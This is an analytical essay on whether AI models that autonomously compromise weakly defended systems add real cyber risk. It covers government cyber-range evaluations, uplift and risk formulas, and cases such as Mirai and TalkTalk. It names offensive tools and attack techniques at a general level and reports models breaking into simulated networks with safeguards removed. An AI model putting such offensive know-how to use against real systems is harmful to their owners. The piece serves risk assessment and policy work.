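# AI attacks on weakly defended systems: absolute capability versus marginal uplift

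## Weakly defended systems and the tests that resemble them

Large language models can now carry out cyberattacks in tests with no human help beyond an initial instruction. The first simulated company network that a model compromised from start to finish was small and poorly defended. A soft target is a deployed system with known, unfixed weaknesses and little or no active defence. People disagree about how worrying a model's success against a soft target should be, and the disagreement depends on the distinction between absolute capability and marginal uplift. Absolute capability is what an AI system can do on a task, regardless of what others could already do without it. Marginal uplift is how much better an attacker does with the AI system than with the best alternative otherwise available. A model can be very good at a task and still give an attacker little marginal uplift if the task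 was already easy.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI tested the model, made by the American company Anthropic, on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network it had built. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

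AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. The model started inside the network, so the test did not cover breaking in, which a real attacker might do with a stolen password or a flaw in an internet-facing machine.

AISI also cautioned that the network had no defensive software and no active defenders, meaning staff who watch for intruders and cut them off. The test did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms on a real network. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. These caveats matter much less for a soft target, which by definition has little active defence, than for a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

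### Flaws, fixes and the tests built on them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as reading private files or running commands. When a flaw becomes public, it usually receives an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. Each entry is identified by a year and a serial number. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to record their activity. A known vulnerability is one with a public record like this, and most also have a fix.

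The maker fixes a weakness by releasing a patch, a corrected piece of software, but it protects a system only after the owner installs it. The time between release and installation is the patch window, and on a neglected system it may never end. Some weaknesses have no CVE number because the fault lies in how the owner set up the system, such as by leaving the factory password unchanged.

An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Writing one can require a detailed understanding of the software, but running someone else's may require very little. Much of the argument about soft targets depends on this difference.

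The simplest test that resembles a weakly defended system is the vulnerable-container test. Evaluators put one piece of software with a known flaw in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, and a model attacks it with no defenders present. Many such tests borrow the format of capture-the-flag contests, in which human hackers break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the capture-the-flag tasks that AISI rates as expert level, and no model could complete any of those before April 2025.

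High scores on such tests need careful interpretation. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) points out that many offensive tests use bugs that already have public write-ups, so a model can earn part of its score by repeating something from its training data. This is a serious defect when testing whether models can discover new flaws, but a smaller one for soft targets, since their flaws are public too. But sceptics can also argue that if the solution was already on the internet, a person could have looked it up.

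A cyber range is a more demanding test, a simulated network of several machines in which an attack takes many linked steps. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved from public capture-the-flag challenges to its own ranges because the older tasks were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defensive monitoring. A range also tests whether a model can keep to a plan, recover from mistakes and apply what it learned on one machine to the next.

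The Last Ones still resembles the container test in that its designers built in a route to the end. AISI describes its early ranges as networks whose vulnerabilities experts have arranged into a sequential chain. A real network may have no such route, although a neglected one may contain several that nobody planned.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had improved on the April results, solving The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and the April version had failed there because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network before reaching any industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI still described both ranges as small and undefended. Help Net Security's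 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI also said the evidence did not show how models would perform against defended enterprise systems.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could almost complete the full simulation in The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The best open-weight model in the comparison, GLM-5.2, trailed these leading models by about seven months on this range. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker cannot monitor or cut off a user who turns to crime.

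AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon stop separating strong models from weaker ones, and it began building harder ranges. It published the first results from the hardest of them, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as finding out whether models could discover an attack path through an enterprise network when nobody had planted one. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The simulated company had separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks or flags suspicious activity. The models' task was to gain administrative control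 of the research systems.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to finishing The Last Ones a few months earlier, failed every time. That contrast is the best available measure of how much harder Zero Energy is. (Mathur's article calls Zero Energy weakly defended, but AISI uses that phrase for The Last Ones.)

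Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

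Zero Energy comes closer to a defended network than anything AISI had reported on before, but it was not actively defended. Its endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team watched the alerts, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI also switched off one of Windows's built-in protections, which did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today.

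A mistake in the set-up matters more than any of these for comparison with the April test. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details, but AISI accepts that the runs began from assumed compromise, meaning the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. AISI's April conclusion was conditional on access to the network having been gained, and the same condition therefore largely applies to the December result. AISI plans to test starting points both outside and inside the network in the next version.

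In other ways, the test may understate what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget or a human steering the model could improve them. However, AISI ran the models without the safeguards against cyberattack that public versions carry, so ordinary customers would get refusals that the evaluators did not.

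As of early December 2026, the strongest models can take over a small simulated network with good security controls if they start with some access and nobody is watching the network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that this result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

Tests on real products suggest that the ability extends beyond simulations. The security laboratory Irregular runs a benchmark called FrontierCyber, which tests models against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the challenges in the easiest band and 30% in the next, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Up-to-date products are harder targets than neglected ones, so these rates probably understate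 what the same model could do to software with a known, unpatched flaw. AISI also used several models to attack a test copy of its own research platform for two weeks, and found and fixed several real configuration faults. Since a specialist security institute had such faults, less careful organisations probably have more.

### Free tools for finding and using known flaws

People were automating attacks on known vulnerabilities long before language models existed. Much of the software for doing so is free, and most of it has a legitimate purpose, which is to help security staff and hired testers check systems with the owner's permission.

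Some of these tools only scan for weaknesses. Nuclei, an open-source scanner from the company ProjectDiscovery, sends requests to a system and compares the replies with a large library of templates. Each template describes the signs of one known vulnerability or common set-up mistake, and volunteers often contribute a new one soon after a flaw becomes public. Nuclei then lists the system's probable weaknesses. A user can scan many systems in one session without knowing how the flaws work.

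Metasploit goes further and lets its user break in. The security researcher H. D. Moore started the project in 2003, and Rapid7 now maintains it with outside contributors. It combines exploits in a standard format with programs that give the user control of a machine once an exploit has worked. The user doesn't have to do the hard part, which is turning a description of a flaw into code that reliably exploits it.

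A ready-made tool is attack software of this kind, written by others and usable without understanding the flaw. An unskilled attacker, whom security professionals often call a script kiddie, can run ready-made tools but cannot write or repair them. Their attack stops if the library has no exploit for a particular flaw, or if the exploit fails because the target differs slightly from what the exploit's author expected. The attacker also has to do most of the planning, such as deciding which machine to try next and what to do with a password found along the way.

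### Two reactions to the same result

A common reaction to AISI's findings is that the missing defenders make the test more realistic, since many organisations have nobody watching their networks either. The NCSC leans towards this view. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live corporate networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses.

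The opposite reaction is that anyone with Metasploit and some patience could already take over a network that has old, public flaws and no one guarding it, so a model's success is better evidence of the network's weakness than of the model's skill. Official statements partly support this. AISI accepts that attackers already compromise networks, and expects AI mainly to help them automate the work. In April it advised installing updates, controlling access and keeping proper logs, and Haigh conceded in December that none of the NCSC's recommendations was new.

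The objection that anyone could already do it compares AI with people working without AI. An earlier complaint compared AI with its predecessors. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported that when Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to about 50 companies in the spring, critics called the limits overblown because the model was not much better than earlier ones. AISI's ranges included no people working without AI, although trials by the research organisation RAND have. AISI also did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. The closest its April results come to a human comparison is an estimate that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. Both sides can use this estimate, because a human could already have carried out the attack, but only one with the skill to link 32 steps together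 and half a working week to work on a single small network.

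## The argument from soft targets and the objection to it

The two reactions to AISI's results disagree about a single inference. Written out in steps, the argument that AI adds serious cyber risk because it can break into soft targets runs as follows:

1. AI models can break into test systems that have known flaws and no active defence.
2. Many deployed systems resemble those test systems in the ways that matter to an attacker.
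3. Therefore, AI models can break into many deployed systems.
4. Therefore, AI models add serious risk to society.

In its April 2026 conclusion about Mythos Preview, AISI asserted a conditional version of step 3 but not step 4. Many benchmark papers are less careful and present a completed task as direct evidence of risk, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) observed in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur. But attackers may not adopt a technique that works in a test, and the damage may be small if they do.

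The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the developer's "marginal-risk" approach, which weighs test results alongside the setting in which people will use the model. Yet the report also treats performance on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, supplied by Irregular, as a meaningful proxy for uplift. Scores on these challenges measure absolute capability, and they are evidence of uplift only when compared with what attackers can do without the model.

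Some doubts about the argument concern step 2. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results from tests where a model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to attacks where the code is hidden. The objection from existing tools does not rely on these doubts.

### What the objection grants and what it denies

The objection can also be written in steps, numbered here from 5 to keep the two arguments apart:

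5. Unskilled attackers with ready-made tools can already break into the same deployed systems.
6. Added risk is the difference in expected harm between a world with AI models and a world without them.
7. An ability that attackers have in both worlds contributes nothing to that difference.
8. Therefore, the models' ability to break into these systems does not show that they add serious risk, unless they change the scale, speed or cost of attacks.

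Someone who makes this objection can accept steps 1 to 3 and dispute only the move from step 3 to step 4. Evidence that another model has completed another undefended range therefore does little to answer the objection, since it supports claims the objector already accepts.

The objection shows that step 4 does not follow from step 3, but step 4 could still be true. People sometimes conclude from the objection that AI adds no risk. That conclusion needs a further premise, that models leave the scale, speed and cost of attacks roughly unchanged, which is a factual claim that needs its own evidence.

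The objection applies only where step 5 is true. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) supports step 5 for simple attacks, stating that people with very little technical knowledge can already use offensive tools, but it adds that more advanced campaigns take skill, teams and infrastructure. A beginner could probably break into a server with one well-known flaw, but probably could not carry out a 32-step attack across a company network, even if nobody is defending it.

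Practitioners have made the objection in milder and stronger forms. The security consultancy TrustedSec, in *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part Infosec Keeps Missing*, complained that coverage of Mythos focused on newly discovered bugs while much compromise happened through "known, old, embarrassingly available paths". But TrustedSec also thought that Mythos would further shorten the time between a flaw's publication and its use in attacks. That is a change in speed, so it falls under the exception in step 8.

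The stronger form of the objection denies the exception too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a campaign. Independent researchers replied that AI agents did not automate attacks much more effectively than decades-old tools, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. They argued in part that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. That part of their argument no longer holds, because about five months later Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones without such input.

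### Capability, uplift and added risk

The three quantities in this dispute have different definitions, and a measurement of one can be a poor guide to the others.

Evaluators can measure absolute capability by testing the model alone, for example as the share of attempts in which it takes over a given network. Marginal uplift is a difference between two results for the same attacker, so one model can give a beginner a great deal of uplift and an expert none. Added risk concerns society as a whole:

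added risk = expected harm with the AI system − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It depends on how many attackers there are, what they want and how defenders respond. Defenders can use AI too, so added risk can be negative even when some attackers gain a lot of uplift. Added risk also depends on what the world without the AI system is assumed to look like.

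Suppose a model can break into 99% of security cameras that still have their factory password, and a free tool can do the same just as quickly and cheaply. The model's absolute capability is very high, but its marginal uplift and added risk are close to zero.

Suppose a weaker model can't complete any attack alone but is good at repairing exploits that fail because the target differs slightly from what the exploit's author expected. An unskilled attacker who uses it succeeds 60% of the time instead of 5%. The model's uplift is large even though its capability at the whole task is zero. The added risk depends on the targets. If only 20 machines in the world run the targeted software, and none holds anything valuable, the added risk is tiny.

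A small uplift can also add a lot of risk. If attackers make 50 million attempts a year and a model raises their success rate from 1% to 1.2%, that adds 100,000 break-ins a year. A trial with a few dozen participants would be unlikely to detect a 0.2-point increase.

Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, is a real example. Language models are good at writing such messages, and many researchers expected a surge. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that the FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable rise in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's phishing count fell sharply that spring, when a provider of free web domains shut down. This suggests that attackers were short of cheap domains rather than well-written messages. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology, and figures from 2023 are weak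 evidence about the models of 2026. Still, the example shows how a real capability can add little risk if it helps with a part of the attack that was not holding attackers back.

### Attackers, attempts, success and loss

To find out where AI could make a difference, it helps to break harm into parts:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber risk from these four factors. For each model, they estimated a baseline in which attackers have no useful AI, and then how the factors change when attackers have it.

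The factors matter differently for soft targets. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year against weak systems and succeed 90% of the time.

| Case | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 9,000 |
| AI improves success only | 1,000 | 10 | 95% | 9,500 |
| AI also multiplies attempts | 1,000 | 100 | 95% | 95,000 |

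The better success rate adds 500 break-ins a year, and raising the number of attempts as well adds another 85,500. If each break-in costs its victim $10,000, the better success rate alone adds $5 million of annual harm, and the two changes together add $860 million.

The softer the target, the less an attacker can gain from greater skill, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If attackers already succeed 90% of the time, they can increase their break-ins by at most 11% through greater skill, however good the model is. The objector is right on this point, which is why the dispute is about scale, speed and cost.

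Murray and colleagues define efficacy uplift as the ratio of the success rate with AI to the success rate without it, and volume uplift as the same ratio for the total number of attempts. In the example, efficacy uplift is about 1.06 and volume uplift is 10, which multiply to give the overall increase of 10.6 times. Because the two factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms to measure how much each contributes, and they attribute about 98% of the increase to volume.

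The success rate at each step matters more when an attack has many steps. Murray and colleagues count an attack as successful only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. An attacker with a 90% chance at each of ten steps completes the whole attack about 35% of the time. With a 95% chance at each step, the figure is about 60%. The five-point improvement therefore increases the number of successful attacks by about 70%, compared with 6% for one-step break-ins. A more reliable attacker may therefore succeed more often even against a neglected company network that is weakly defended at every point.

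Reducing the work an attack takes can increase both the number of attempts and the number of attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes human labour as the bottleneck that has limited cyberattacks, and warns that replacing it with AI could produce far more of them. *The Myths of Mythos*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, makes a similar point about criminals, who choose targets according to what else they could do with their time. If each attack takes less effort, more targets become worth attacking. Faster attackers can also reach systems before their owners install a fix.

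The objection's list of exceptions should probably also include loss per success. A beginner who gets into a company's server with a ready-made tool may not know which files are valuable or how to reach the next machine. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list searching a compromised system for valuable material among the things language models could do for attackers. AI could therefore increase the harm from break-ins that beginners could already carry out, even if the number of break-ins stayed the same.

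Murray and colleagues' results do not match the invented example well. In seven of their nine scenarios, the models available in October 2025 increased total risk. No single factor was the main cause in all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. The reasons given were that more attempts draw more police attention and require more infrastructure. One explanation for the mismatch is that their scenarios involve multi-step attacks, in which the chance of success has more room to rise.

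These results deserve little weight, however. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses through internet-facing software. For the others, a language model played the part of various experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. Where both made estimates, the humans expected much larger increases in risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers in decisions.

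Other attempts to fill in the formula have lacked enough data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) starts from an assumed total of $500 billion in yearly cyber harm and divides it among types of attack. The figures for each type were chosen to add up to that total, so raising one means lowering another. The paper presents them as illustrations and recommends replacing them with survey data, insurance claims and records of ransom payments.

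### A limited supply of soft targets

The multiplication above assumes that attackers never run out of new machines to attack. But the number of soft targets is finite, so as attempts increase, attackers will more often reach a machine that someone else has already broken into.

Suppose there are M soft targets and B break-ins, spread among them at random. The expected number of machines broken into at least once is approximately:

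distinct victims = M × (1 − e^(−B/M))

If there are 20,000 soft targets, then 9,000 break-ins affect about 7,200 of them, and 95,000 break-ins affect about 19,800. The number of break-ins rises more than tenfold, but the number of victims less than triples. With 200,000 soft targets, the same increase in break-ins raises the number of victims from about 8,800 to 75,600, which is much closer to the result of simple multiplication.

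A second break-in on the same machine usually does less damage than the first. A ransomware gang may find that another gang has already encrypted the files, and stolen data is worth less once someone else is selling it. Some owners will also repair a machine after an attack, which removes it from the pool of easy targets, while newly published flaws add others. Attackers facing this competition may turn to somewhat harder targets, where a model's skill would start to matter again.

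How much harm AI could add therefore depends on how many soft targets attackers currently leave alone. If criminals already break into most neglected machines every year, extra attempts will produce few new victims. But if they ignore most of these machines because each isn't worth their time, cheap automation could increase harm substantially. The objection that anyone *could* already break into these systems is consistent with both cases, so it can't settle the matter without evidence of how often anyone does.

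### The marginal-risk framework of 2024

The best-known demand for this kind of comparison comes from the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much such models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. They called this marginal risk. Despite the name, it corresponds to added risk rather than marginal uplift, because it takes in society's defences as well as the attacker's abilities. Their framework has six steps:

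1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Assess the evidence that open models add risk beyond this.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the analysis.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said these six could not by themselves show an increase in risk, but did not say they were wrong.

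The researchers then applied the framework to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software, and in February 2024 judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had free tools for this, including Metasploit and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to see whether it fails. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the work with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems.

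This verdict is easy to apply too broadly. It concerned finding flaws, whereas an attack on a soft target uses flaws already known. Kapoor and colleagues warned against lumping different cyber threats together, and named malware creation as one that needed a separate analysis.

They also did not treat the existence of an older tool as decisive. In their other worked case, the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable even though Photoshop had made such images possible for years. They did so because people without expertise could now make the images far more easily and victims had already suffered harm.

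The evidence on cyberattacks has also changed since 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes state-linked groups using AI to analyse published vulnerabilities, and underground markets selling ready-made AI tools to less skilled attackers. These findings cover general-purpose AI as a whole, so they do not directly overturn a verdict about open models, but that verdict can no longer be assumed to hold.

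Kapoor and colleagues listed the assumptions behind their verdict, including that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools for finding vulnerabilities. This has partly held true for large organisations. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to major technology, security and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

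Smaller organisations have done worse. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (June 2026) reported that high costs and changing restrictions made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized businesses to use the most advanced American models consistently. The experts Axios consulted thought these businesses could defend themselves without those models.

The researchers also assumed that defenders would invest in these tools and update their security practices. This assumption is false by definition for soft targets, and doubtful for some important systems too. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a 2024 survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried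 about interrupting operations, problems that better tools for finding flaws do not solve.

Their remaining assumption was that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have since improved a great deal, but this does not show which side has gained more. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (April 2026) doubted that autonomous hacking would give either side a permanent advantage. Even if that is right, a temporary advantage for attackers could harm organisations that take months to install a patch.

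### The same comparison in company rules

AI developers have written similar comparisons into their model release policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a dangerous capability only if, among other conditions, the harm is "net new", meaning that existing tools could not produce it at that scale, for that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker. A model that broke into soft targets one at a time, as slowly and expensively as a beginner, would not meet this condition, though it might if it did so at a hundredth of the cost.

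OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws a similar line between two tiers of cyber capability. A model is in the lowest tier if the help it gives is equivalent to public resources, and it reaches the next tier when it gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks to larger operations. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the examples for the lowest tier include coordinated campaigns against several organisations.

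Attacks on soft targets also fit poorly with the framework's measure of severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In the invented example above, AI adds $860 million in losses a year, spread across 86,000 break-ins of $10,000 each, all far below the threshold.

Other companies' rules do not specify how large the difference must be. One developer's policy sets its limit at "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the policy for never defining how much uplift is material.

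The objection from existing tools has little force at the top of OpenAI's scale. The *Preparedness Framework* reserves its Critical level for models that can, for instance, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, and nobody argues that beginners with free tools could already do that. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

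## What "already exploitable by anyone" means, and how far it is true

The objection from existing tools depends on step 5, the claim that unskilled attackers with ready-made tools can already break into the systems that AI models break into. This could mean that a beginner can find and break into *some* soft target, which is almost certainly true, or that a beginner can break into *any given* soft target, which is much harder to support. The objection requires something close to the stronger claim. If models can break into soft targets that beginners cannot, the models may give many people an ability that only skilled criminals had before.

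How far the claim holds depends on what stands between a beginner and the system:

| Kind of soft target | Example | What a beginner still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked system | A camera with its factory password, or a control panel open to the internet | The address and perhaps a password |
| System with a public exploit | A server that lacks the patch for a famous flaw | The right tool |
| System with a published flaw but no reliable public exploit | A server with an obscure flaw that has only a written description | Working code, which someone must write or repair |
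| System that needs custom work | A company's own web application, or a network that an intruder must cross machine by machine | Decisions and code fitted to that one target |

One organisation can fall into several rows. An intruder might log in to a company's remote-access service with a leaked password and then need custom work to get through the internal network. Tests also fall into different rows. A vulnerable-container test resembles a server with a published flaw, while The Last Ones requires custom work.

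### Unlocked systems

Step 5 is strongest for systems that attackers can enter without an exploit. One example is Mirai, a botnet (a group of infected machines under an attacker's control) that spread through internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers in late 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs how it grew. Mirai contacted internet addresses more or less at random. When a device offered a remote login, Mirai tried 10 username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and had about 600,000 at its peak. Its operators used them for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working.

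The researchers concluded that "novice malicious techniques" could capture enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. But Mirai's three creators were not novices. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, they looked for previously undisclosed flaws as well as known ones. An earlier botnet, BASHLITE, had also guessed factory passwords, using 6 usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai's creators added a longer list and a much faster way of scanning for devices. Anyone could already log in to these cameras, but the harm grew sharply once skilled programmers automated the work well. This is the exception for scale in step 8, and it happened without AI.

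One of the creators posted Mirai's source code on a criminal forum at the end of September 2016, and dozens of variants followed. Three weeks later, a group that included a juvenile used a variant to attack Sony's PlayStation Network. The attack hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable or unreliable for several hours. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in revenue, according to the US Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*.

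The group was probably not made up only of beginners, although this looks like a case of young people doing great damage with someone else's code. Sources told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that a person known as Vamp was principally responsible for the attack on Dyn and did most of the programming for another botnet, Satori.

Company networks can also lack basic protections. Rapid7 (2026) reported that in 43.9% of the incidents it handled in 2025, attackers got in through a valid account without multi-factor authentication (a second check, such as a code sent to a phone). Exposed services accounted for another 7.0%, and exploited vulnerabilities for 24.6%.

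These figures don't show how the attackers got the passwords. Default passwords are public, and reused ones may have leaked. VICE noted in its report on AutoSploit, a hacking tool released in 2018, that some lower-tier hackers already ran programs to try leaked logins on other accounts. Tricking an employee into giving up a password takes more than running a program.

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 47% of businesses had two-factor authentication for at least some of their networks or applications. The figure was 90% for businesses with at least 250 employees and 43% for those with fewer than ten. Without this second check, anyone with the right password can log in, so step 5 holds with few reservations.

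### Systems with a public exploit

AutoSploit combined two existing tools. It found possible victims through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and took its exploits from Metasploit. SecurityWeek's *AutoSploit* reported that using the tool took no great skill. Metasploit's contributors had already done the difficult work of writing the exploits, and AutoSploit mainly made them more convenient to use.

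The experts SecurityWeek consulted disagreed about how much that convenience mattered. Jarno Niemela of the security company F-Secure thought AutoSploit made something very easy a bit easier, and mentioned that his son had learned Metasploit at age 10. David Harley of ESET, another security company, agreed that the basic functions were already available, but thought AutoSploit reduced the knowledge an attacker needed and might bring in more unskilled people.

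Both could be right, since a small drop in difficulty can matter if many people were almost able to carry out the attack before. Harley also expected some of the exploits to work less well on well-protected systems, because security companies watch Metasploit and build defences against it, but those defences help weakly defended systems very little.

SecurityWeek's article gives no count of systems that anyone broke into with AutoSploit. In the 2015 breach at TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, intruders reached the personal details of 156,959 customers, including bank details for 15,656 of them. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its findings in *TalkTalk cyber attack*. The intruders got in through three old web pages that TalkTalk had acquired with another company's UK business. They used SQL injection, in which an attacker slips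 database commands into a web page that fails to filter them out.

TalkTalk closely fits the definition of a soft target. SQL injection had been well understood for more than ten years, and a fix for the bug in TalkTalk's database software had been available for over three and a half years. The ICO also found that TalkTalk did nothing about two earlier SQL injection attacks, in July and September of that year, because it was not monitoring the pages.

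A boy who was 17 when he appeared in court found the vulnerability. He used sqlmap, a free program that looks for this type of flaw, according to a prosecutor quoted in Decision Marketing's *17-year-old lad pleads guilty to TalkTalk ‘car crash’*. He shared the details online, and attackers then targeted the website more than 14,000 times, according to HuffPost UK's *TalkTalk Data Hack Boy Given Rehabilitation Order And Has Tech Devices Seized* (2016). TalkTalk put the cost of the breach at £42 million. The boy's solicitor argued that he played only a small part, and the boy told magistrates he was "just showing off to my mates", according to BBC News' *Boy, 17, admits TalkTalk hacking offences*.

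The boy needed little skill to find the flaw because sqlmap's programmers had already built that skill into the tool. It is less clear how much skill the other attackers needed. Silicon UK's *Staffordshire Pair Jailed For Role In Massive TalkTalk Breach* reported that the judge who jailed two of them spoke of their "extraordinary talent" and called the attack sophisticated. She also said that others had started it.

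The ICO called it a common type of attack with known defences. Its account is better evidence of how hard the break-in was, because its technical staff examined the systems. But some of the participants were probably much more skilled than a script kiddie. KrebsOnSecurity's sources said that Vamp, the person they linked to the Dyn attack, was also involved in this one.

Many organisations still leave known flaws open for weeks or longer. In the UK government's latest survey, from August to December 2025, only 34% of businesses and 20% of charities had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. The business figure was 32% in the previous edition, and the government does not list the change as significant.

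These figures are an imperfect guide to practice. Some businesses without a policy may still update quickly because their software does so automatically, while others may ignore the policy they have. The survey also excludes sole traders and most of the public sector. Still, a two-week policy is not especially strict. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined serious flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and that have public demonstration code. For half of them, the code appeared within 12 days of disclosure.

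### Published flaws without a reliable exploit

Step 5 is much weaker for flaws that nobody has turned into working public code, which include most published flaws. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 470,921 reports of proofs of concept (code or steps that demonstrate a flaw) from 13 public sources. The reports covered only 21.1% of the 234,982 entries in the CVE catalogue as of July 2024. The true share is probably higher, because most reports gave no CVE number.

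VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, found a similar figure for newer flaws. By the end of 2025, 26% of flaws with a 2025 CVE number had public code or exploit details. However, VulnCheck warned that AI-generated code had driven part of the recent growth, and that much of this code did not work or was fake.

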